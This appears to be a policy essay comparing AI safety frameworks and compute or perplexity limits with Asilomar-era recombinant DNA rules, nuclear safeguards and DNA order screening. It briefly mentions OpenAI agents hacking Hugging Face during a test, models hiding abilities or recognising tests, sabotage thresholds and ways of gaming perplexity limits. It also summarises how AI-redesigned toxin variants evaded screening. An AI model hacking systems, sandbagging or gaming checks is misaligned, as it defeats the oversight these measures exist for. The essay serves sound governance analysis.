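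Chan and colleagues, a group that included both men, published one part of the work in *Science* in 1979. They inserted polyoma DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and gave the result to mice and mouse cells. Some of the phages carried one copy of the DNA and others carried two copies joined end to end. Polyoma DNA is a closed loop that has to be cut open before it is inserted, and a single opened copy cannot easily become a working virus again. The double copy was close to a worst case because it contained one complete, uninterrupted set of genes, from which a cell could cut out a whole virus.

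The single copies never infected anything, and the double copies, when injected, were at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself. No preparation infected a mouse that swallowed it, which was reassuring because laboratory workers had until recently drawn liquids into pipettes by mouth.

These results applied to one virus and one kind of host. They were good evidence about the second type of experiment in the 1974 letter, but they could not show what would happen if someone gave bacteria a gene for a toxin.

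Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual experiments could not turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. NIH substantially revised the guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma papers were published, and then revised them about every three months. By the early 1980s, researchers could do most K-12 experiments at the lowest level.

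### Did the system learn, or was the risk always small?

Admirers of this history say that the scientists learned from evidence, because they began with strict rules, paid for research into the hazard and loosened the rules as the results came in. Critics reply that the risk had been small all along and the rules mostly wasted researchers' time. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became one of the best-known critics. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* (2018) calls the meeting a watershed in regulation but notes that its broader implications are still controversial.

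Both readings fit the facts. The critics seem to be right about the size of the risk for the work that the scientists tested. But Berg and his colleagues had almost no data in 1974, so being right about the risk does not settle what they should have done then. The general pause lasted about seven months, a modest delay for excluding a possible epidemic, although researchers on tumour viruses waited much longer.

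The critics have a better case on the narrower point that other specialists had some of the missing knowledge. The Asilomar participants noted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria infect people or survive in the wild, and they recommended working with scientists who did. If those specialists had been more involved from the beginning, NIH might have written milder rules in 1976.

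As far as anyone knows, no laboratory made a recombinant organism that could have caused a disaster, so containment was never tested against the danger it was designed for and can't be credited with preventing one. The history does support a way of handling uncertainty, which is to pause the work with stated conditions for resuming it, set the strictness of controls by a rough estimate of risk, and fund experiments that might show the fears to be unfounded.

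### AI Safety Levels

The physical containment levels of the 1970s developed into the biosafety levels, numbered 1 to 4, that laboratories now use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on these in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, published in September 2023. In a later post on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist when it was written but might emerge quickly.

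The policy relied on if-then commitments, which required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model crossed a capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic science education who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. The matching safeguards included filters on what users could ask and better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

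Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away and expected to know more as they came closer. The biologists at Asilomar similarly postponed some experiments, but they said that nobody should do them until better containment was available, whereas Anthropic planned to keep developing models while it wrote the rules for the higher levels. It had also promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

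Anthropic found even the detailed parts of the policy hard to comply with. The first version called for tests that would give warning before a model reached a threshold, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods). In its record of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that nobody could predict such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. The October 2024 version replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

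In the same revision, Anthropic reclassified a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It no longer thought the ability, at the level first described, called for level 3 safeguards. NIH also lowered its requirements after reconsidering them, but it answered to the public and had experimental results to support the change, while Anthropic was revising a rule for itself, mainly on its own judgement.

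### Level 3 without a clear threshold

Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It was no longer confident that the model fell below the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model crossed it.

The company later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may be little help to an amateur in a laboratory. To find out, Anthropic supported a large trial with real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and the trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended.

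It was sensible for Anthropic to act despite the doubt, because it found that it could introduce the safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. Some other companies built similar filters against biological weapons. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it might have gone without the safeguards for as long as the tests stayed inconclusive.

In the same month as the activation, Anthropic revised the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that amateurs were more likely to misuse a model by evading its filters than by obtaining stolen weights. That may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the change reflects a better understanding of the threat or a lower standard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month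 gap in the filters that it had failed to notice earlier.

### The policy in force in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. On 2 December 2026, its policy page listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

The main commitment Anthropic dropped was its promise to keep its own models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is more demanding, and Anthropic says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

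Its other reasons were that ambiguous test results made a weak case for government action, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

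Anthropic also mostly dropped the safety levels. It still uses the term for safeguards already in place, but it decided that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid. It now recommends that developers who cross a threshold make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause catastrophic harm. Two of the policy's four thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research.

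Instead of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. It still makes some conditional promises. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them. It admits that it often won't know whether either condition applies.

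*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, assessed the change and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not keep. This is reasonable as a comparison between two documents, but an if-then commitment is meant to bind a company when the condition is met and the promise has become hard to keep. Anthropic rewrote its commitments before reaching the levels it expected to be hardest to meet, which suggests that a voluntary policy cannot bind a company in this way.

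### A threshold met by forecast

The automated research threshold was the new policy's first serious test. The fear is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. Developers reach the threshold if they have models that could replace all their research staff at a competitive cost, or if they "observe or expect" AI progress to double in speed for reasons that probably include automation, with further acceleration likely to follow.

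The policy gives an example of progress doubling in speed. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for an effective increase of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years would give an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled in speed if it increases that much in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the speed, because twice the effort does not always produce twice the progress.

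Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that it had been hard to make precise. The July version excludes cases where progress is steady but would have slowed without AI.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

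Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97, very close to 2, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not attribute the crossing to any current model. Counting expectations was probably wise, because benchmark results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

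But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. The public therefore cannot judge whether Anthropic's published conclusions were right.

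Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any work. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour more systematically and submit its reports to outside review. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

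Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. He also calls for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. A pause in general release addresses the concern about misuse better than the concern behind this threshold, because a company can automate its research with a model it never releases.

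### Other developers' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and by 2026 eleven other companies had done so. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks and found them particularly weak at dealing with the unexpected. Most companies scored close to zero for committing to look for risks they had not already listed. All scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

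The study also warned that if companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors', they could all lower their standards together. Anthropic scored highest, but the study assessed its policy before the 2026 rewrite, which made some of its promises depend on what competitors do.

Similar thresholds have spread beyond the American companies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer near a yellow line adds protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may have to restrict further development or release. They also point to a useful provision in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories should define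 at least one capability level that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might pass it. This makes it harder to leave the upper levels undefined, though it does not tell developers which safeguards to use.

### Where the analogy fails

A laboratory usually assigns a microbe to a biosafety level according to the disease it causes, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. Recombinant organisms had no such record, and in that respect they were more like AI models than like ordinary pathogens. Biologists could still choose a level before starting an experiment, based on the source of the DNA. An AI developer has to train a model before testing what it can do, so a model that may need containing already exists by the time the developer can assess it.

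The tests can also miss abilities. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes, whereas biologists do not have to worry that bacteria will notice a test.

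Rowe and Martin could test the feared event on a small scale, with a virus harmless to people, and their result remained useful because K-12 was much the same a year later. Researchers can also test whether AI helps amateurs with laboratory work, but the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. A realistic test for loss of control could itself be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test.

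Containment also means something different when the aim is to sell the product. A P4 laboratory succeeds if nothing gets out, but Anthropic's level 3 safeguards have to work while the public uses the model. They are closer to the weakened bacteria of EK2, which had lost the ability to survive outside the laboratory and were meant to be safe even after an escape. But a filter leaves a model's dangerous knowledge intact, and a thief could run stolen weights without the filter.

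Anthropic's policy goes further than many safety rules in that its risk reports cover some models the company uses only internally. The company also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that one of these models poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than its earlier models. But the policy covers only Anthropic, which can amend it with its own board's approval. NIH's rules also had gaps, but NIH controlled the grants that most academic biologists depended on, so a scientist could not rewrite the rules when they got in the way of an experiment.

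The two cases differ most in what those who pause stand to lose. Berg and his colleagues asked every laboratory in the world to stop the same experiments at the same time, so a scientist who complied did not expect to fall behind. The field was small, few people were making money from it, and the main pause lasted months. An AI company that stops alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that carry on, and it may have no equivalent of the polyoma experiment for judging when it can safely start again.

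## Nuclear material limits and limits on training compute

Several governments have written AI rules that apply above a set amount of training compute, which developers can estimate before they have a model to test. Nuclear safeguards also rely on measuring an input. Inspectors cannot observe a government's intentions, so they track its plutonium and uranium. This technique works better for AI chips than for the models trained on them.

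### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every party except the five recognised nuclear powers to put all its nuclear material under safeguards. Each of these countries declares what material it has and where, then reports changes.

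The checking is mostly bookkeeping. The operator of a plant measures what enters and leaves, and stops from time to time to measure everything on site. Inspectors compare the books with the stock by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. Inspectors then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

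opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A store that begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 101 kg, 9 kg is missing.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work.

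These amounts are based on physics, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. Critics think 8 kg is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and the US government has said that 4 kg could be enough. Even so, eighty years of better bomb design have reduced the figure by only a small factor, and it will not fall much further next year.

A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% cannot account for 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA supplements its bookkeeping with seals and cameras. Inspectors used to look mainly at what countries declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them test for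 traces of undeclared work.

Detecting a violation does not stop it. In 1992 the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The country later left the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied this kind of limit to AI in the United States. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an amount that no known model had yet used. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The order also covered data centres able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and their safety test results.

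The order relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry to make military supplies. The Act also lets the government collect information about what industry can produce. Biden used this power, which was meant for checking whether the country could make enough of something it needed, to find out whether companies were making something dangerous. Critics called this a misuse of the law, and no court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Act's information powers were also a weak basis for anything beyond reporting, such as stopping a dangerous training run.

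The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects officials to rely on the threshold anyway, because they have few staff and need some way to decide which models to examine.

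California's frontier AI law of 2025, which requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, defines a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training of the same model. A state department must review the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it. A draft national AI law in China also used a compute threshold, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

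Developers can estimate the number with simple arithmetic. A model reads its training text in short pieces called tokens, and each token requires about six operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model with 1 trillion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations,

which would put it above the European threshold and just below the Californian one.

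### How a fixed threshold loses its target

Unlike the critical mass of plutonium, the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, because researchers find better ways to train models. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The table shows how the computing needed would fall at that rate for an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations.

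| Time since the first model | Operations needed | Chips running for a year | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 7,900 | At the limit | Yes |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,300 | No | Yes |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 220 | No | No |

*Effect of a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. Each chip is assumed to do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in training.*

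If bomb designers made progress at this rate, the significant quantity of plutonium would fall from 8 kg to 1.3 kg in a year and to about 220 grams in two.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut gives regulators about 15 months before a model with the same ability can be trained with less compute than the new threshold. The estimate is uncertain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assumes only a threefold gain in its example of a normal year. At that rate, a tenfold cut would last about 25 months, which is still a short time for a legislature to act.

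A model can also gain abilities after training. "Reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more computing for each question. A law that counts only training compute misses this additional computing. Caputo points out that the European Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, a phrase that would be hard to read as covering the computing used to answer users.

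In December 2026 Anthropic provided evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already misses some frontier models. Replying to OpenAI's proposal for a different measure, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that reliance on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This claim needs confirmation from OpenAI, because the agents in that incident were OpenAI's and McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

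A reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* notes that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's very largest models being above the limit. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, puts leading models at about 10²⁷.

Anthropic supported the Californian threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ operations for large developers. Anthropic says the lower threshold would probably affect it more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies and so favour rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. Some fairly small companies could afford that, so his objection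 has some force against a rule that covers everyone. It has much less force if the rule exempts small developers, as Anthropic's recommendation seems to. On the same assumptions, a $6 million training run like DeepSeek's would use about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both thresholds.

Belfield, by contrast, expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it would cover only a handful of the newest systems. Whether it should go up or down depends on what a government fears. The threshold should rise as the largest models grow if the fear is that those models will have unknown abilities, but it has to fall if the fear is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, that takes less compute to develop over time. A single threshold cannot both rise and fall, and the laws passed so far do not clearly specify either direction.

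### Why regulators still count compute

A compute threshold can apply before anyone is at risk. Belfield agrees that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn about these only after training, and sometimes after release. By then a thief could already have taken the model. A developer planning a training run of 10²⁶ operations can tell the government months earlier.

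A large run is also hard to hide. At the chip speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 25,000 chips nearly four months, in a building with a conspicuous electricity supply. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a run 2,000 times that size might be possible by 2030 and would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

A compute threshold places little burden on developers if crossing it only prompts a report or a closer look. Few companies train such models, and they already do much of the planning and risk assessment that a regulator would ask to see. Used this way, the threshold is a first filter, much as a missing 8 kg of plutonium starts an investigation without proving that anyone has built a bomb. In Belfield's later stages, a developer would need approval before training. An unnecessary refusal could then prevent a useful model from being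 trained, which would do far more harm than an unnecessary report.

A filter that wrongly lets models through is harder to defend. The European design handles this problem better than California's, at least in principle, because the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, though it still has to find that model among many others. Caputo suggests that regulators should require more transparency and also monitor other inputs, such as data and the computing power used to run models.

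### An IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. That body would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards and restrict how people could use it.

Belfield proposes a more detailed version, in which an International AI Agency would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes would begin by testing models together. Countries would then agree on safeguards, and the agency would monitor whether national regulators applied them, eventually with trial inspections of data centres. It would also promote AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

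A second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to join. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The nuclear treaty similarly gave countries access to civilian technology in exchange for giving up weapons. This incentive is weaker for a country that can make its own chips, and a country with a large stockpile could wait years before it needed more.

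Chips suit this kind of accounting because each is a physical object that can be in only one place. An agency could give each chip an identity number, register its owner and check at random that the owner still had it. There are also very few suppliers. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item on the main nuclear export list, but only one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips.

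Inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know what they are doing, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Belfield describes a partial solution in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's work stays secret. Inspectors can reweigh stored plutonium, but they would have to make these checks while the chips were running, because a finished calculation leaves only records that the company could alter.

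Bookkeeping cannot detect the copying of model weights. Stealing 9 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 9 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory of the developer's data centre would not reveal the theft. The copy may be small enough to carry on a few hard drives. An agency could inspect a company's computer security, but in 2024 Belfield found that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to stop criminal gangs.

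Knowledge of training methods is just as hard to contain, and better methods weaken chip monitoring, the part of the system that does work. The commenter backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. One plan assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because an agency would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. An agency might find all the chips if a dangerous model needs 7,900 of them for a year, but if it needs only 220, the agency would have to track groups of chips that a university or a medium-sized company could own.

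Belfield acknowledged this dependence. He assumed that progress would continue to come mainly from more computing, and wrote that his proposals would be "much less motivating" after large gains in algorithms or in training spread across many sites. Kaplan's account, in which algorithms contributed most of the recent progress, suggests that this assumption has already weakened. A chip agency could still be worth having, because the newest and largest systems need the most hardware, and a country that trains one first would face inspection before it knew what the system could do. The agency would give the world some months of warning about a new ability, but much less control over who acquired it later.

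### Perplexity as a replacement

Training compute does not reflect improvements in algorithms, so a regulator could instead measure what the training achieved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

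To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The "loss" is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model, which always gives the correct token a probability of one in two, has a lower perplexity of 2.

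OpenAI published its own scores with the proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these scores, which use the logarithmic scale of loss, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman also called for limits on superintelligence and for safeguards before each step up.

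A perplexity limit does not go out of date the way a compute limit does. If a new method lets a company reach the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the limit still applies at that loss. Researchers can also forecast loss fairly well from the planned compute and data, so a developer would often know in advance that a run was likely to cross the limit.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code, and this can add a great deal of ability without improving the loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the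 same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149.

OpenAI's own graph shows the same gap between perplexity and capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Since the start of 2026, the loss has instead improved faster than capabilities. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in measured capabilities.

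Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The limit could therefore make the restricted models less safe, which is a worse fault than being incomplete. Companies could also discover better training methods while they waited for the limit to rise, then apply them all at once.

His remaining objection is that loss is easy to game. Under a limit, a company would want a worse score, whereas on most tests it would cheat to get a better one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, and so never writes it, has infinite perplexity on any test that contains a Z, yet it could be brilliant in every other way. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss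 a subtler way of raising the loss.

Comparing companies' perplexity scores is difficult even when everyone is honest. Developers use different test passages and cut text into tokens differently, and a long token is usually harder to guess than a short one. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test. They support the proposal despite its faults because it would slow development somewhat and the industry could improve the standard later, but they would prefer it to restrict research on better algorithms too. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning, in which case a perplexity limit agreed now would come too late.

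Anthropic would combine measurements of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to companies' internal processes. These measurements track the danger more directly than operation counts or perplexity, but they are much harder to write into a law, and the evaluators would again depend on tests that a model may recognise.

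## DNA order screening and AI-designed proteins

A government can check what people make with an AI model instead of judging the model by its training compute or perplexity. Someone who uses AI to design a harmful protein still needs the DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies already screen orders for known pathogens and toxins. Since 2023 they have been extending this screening to proteins that AI has redesigned, although there is no public record of an attack using such a protein.

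### Screening by resemblance

A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA encodes this order in units called nucleotides, with three nucleotides specifying each amino acid. Some poisons, including ricin, are proteins.

DNA order screening began in response to several alarming events. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, and private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. By then the leading suppliers had formed the International Gene Synthesis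 Consortium, which agrees on shared screening practices and now has more than 40 members.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that DNA suppliers make when they screen orders. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and checks that the institution is legitimate and the stated purpose is plausible. Its software also compares the ordered sequence with databases of pathogens and toxins. If the match is close enough, the supplier reviews the order before deciding whether to fill it.

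The screening software works well for its intended purpose. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. False alarms can be a bigger nuisance. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the best-known program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to something dangerous.

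DNA suppliers use a protein's resemblance to known harmful proteins as a proxy for danger because they can't list every harmful protein. An average protein has about 300 amino acids, so there are 20³⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁹⁰, possible chains of that length. The proxy works for natural proteins because those with similar sequences often have similar functions.

Suppliers have had to fix DNA order screening before. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and biologists began rewriting genes to work better in a particular host. The rewritten DNA no longer resembled the original, even though the protein hadn't changed, so suppliers that had compared only DNA started comparing proteins too. AI-designed proteins make the protein comparison less reliable.

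### The redesign experiment

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its shape but escaped screening, much as a paraphrase can escape plagiarism software that looks for copied phrases. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of ricin on a computer. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that when the team sent these versions to four DNA companies, nearly all passed screening.

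The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), covered 62 toxins, most already subject to export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. The team generated roughly 76,000 variants of these 72 proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but did much worse on the variants, and one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. After the developers updated their software, detection rose to about 97%. *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (Science News) reports that about 3% still got through.

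The danger from that 3% is hard to judge because nobody made the proteins. The team used computer predictions of each variant's shape to estimate which ones might still work, and the developers concentrated on catching those. Predicted shape is another proxy, so some of the variants that escaped may be useless, and some that were predicted not to work may work.

Because of the proteins it tested, the study is also better evidence about poisons than about engineered pandemics, which are the greater fear. A toxin such as ricin cannot spread from person to person, and a single viral protein is only part of a virus.

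Later work was mostly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, much of the same team, tested whether the updated tools could recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments of their DNA. Two of the four tools could do this reliably with fragments of only 50 nucleotides, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The paper also cites a laboratory study that took harmless proteins from AI design to a physical test. That study found evidence that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape updated screening and still leave it working.

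Wittmann and colleagues used harmless stand-ins, as in the polyoma experiments of the 1970s. Their result may not hold for as long, because AI design tools keep improving, which the researchers expect to make screening by resemblance less effective. James Diggans, a co-author of the study who runs biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, would like the original experiment repeated every six months.

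### Why the repair was quick

On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the first fix, for ricin, reached all the major screening platforms within a week or two. The team then spent months checking that similar fixes worked for other proteins, and told the wider industry in about July 2024. Legislatures usually take much longer than that to revise a compute threshold.

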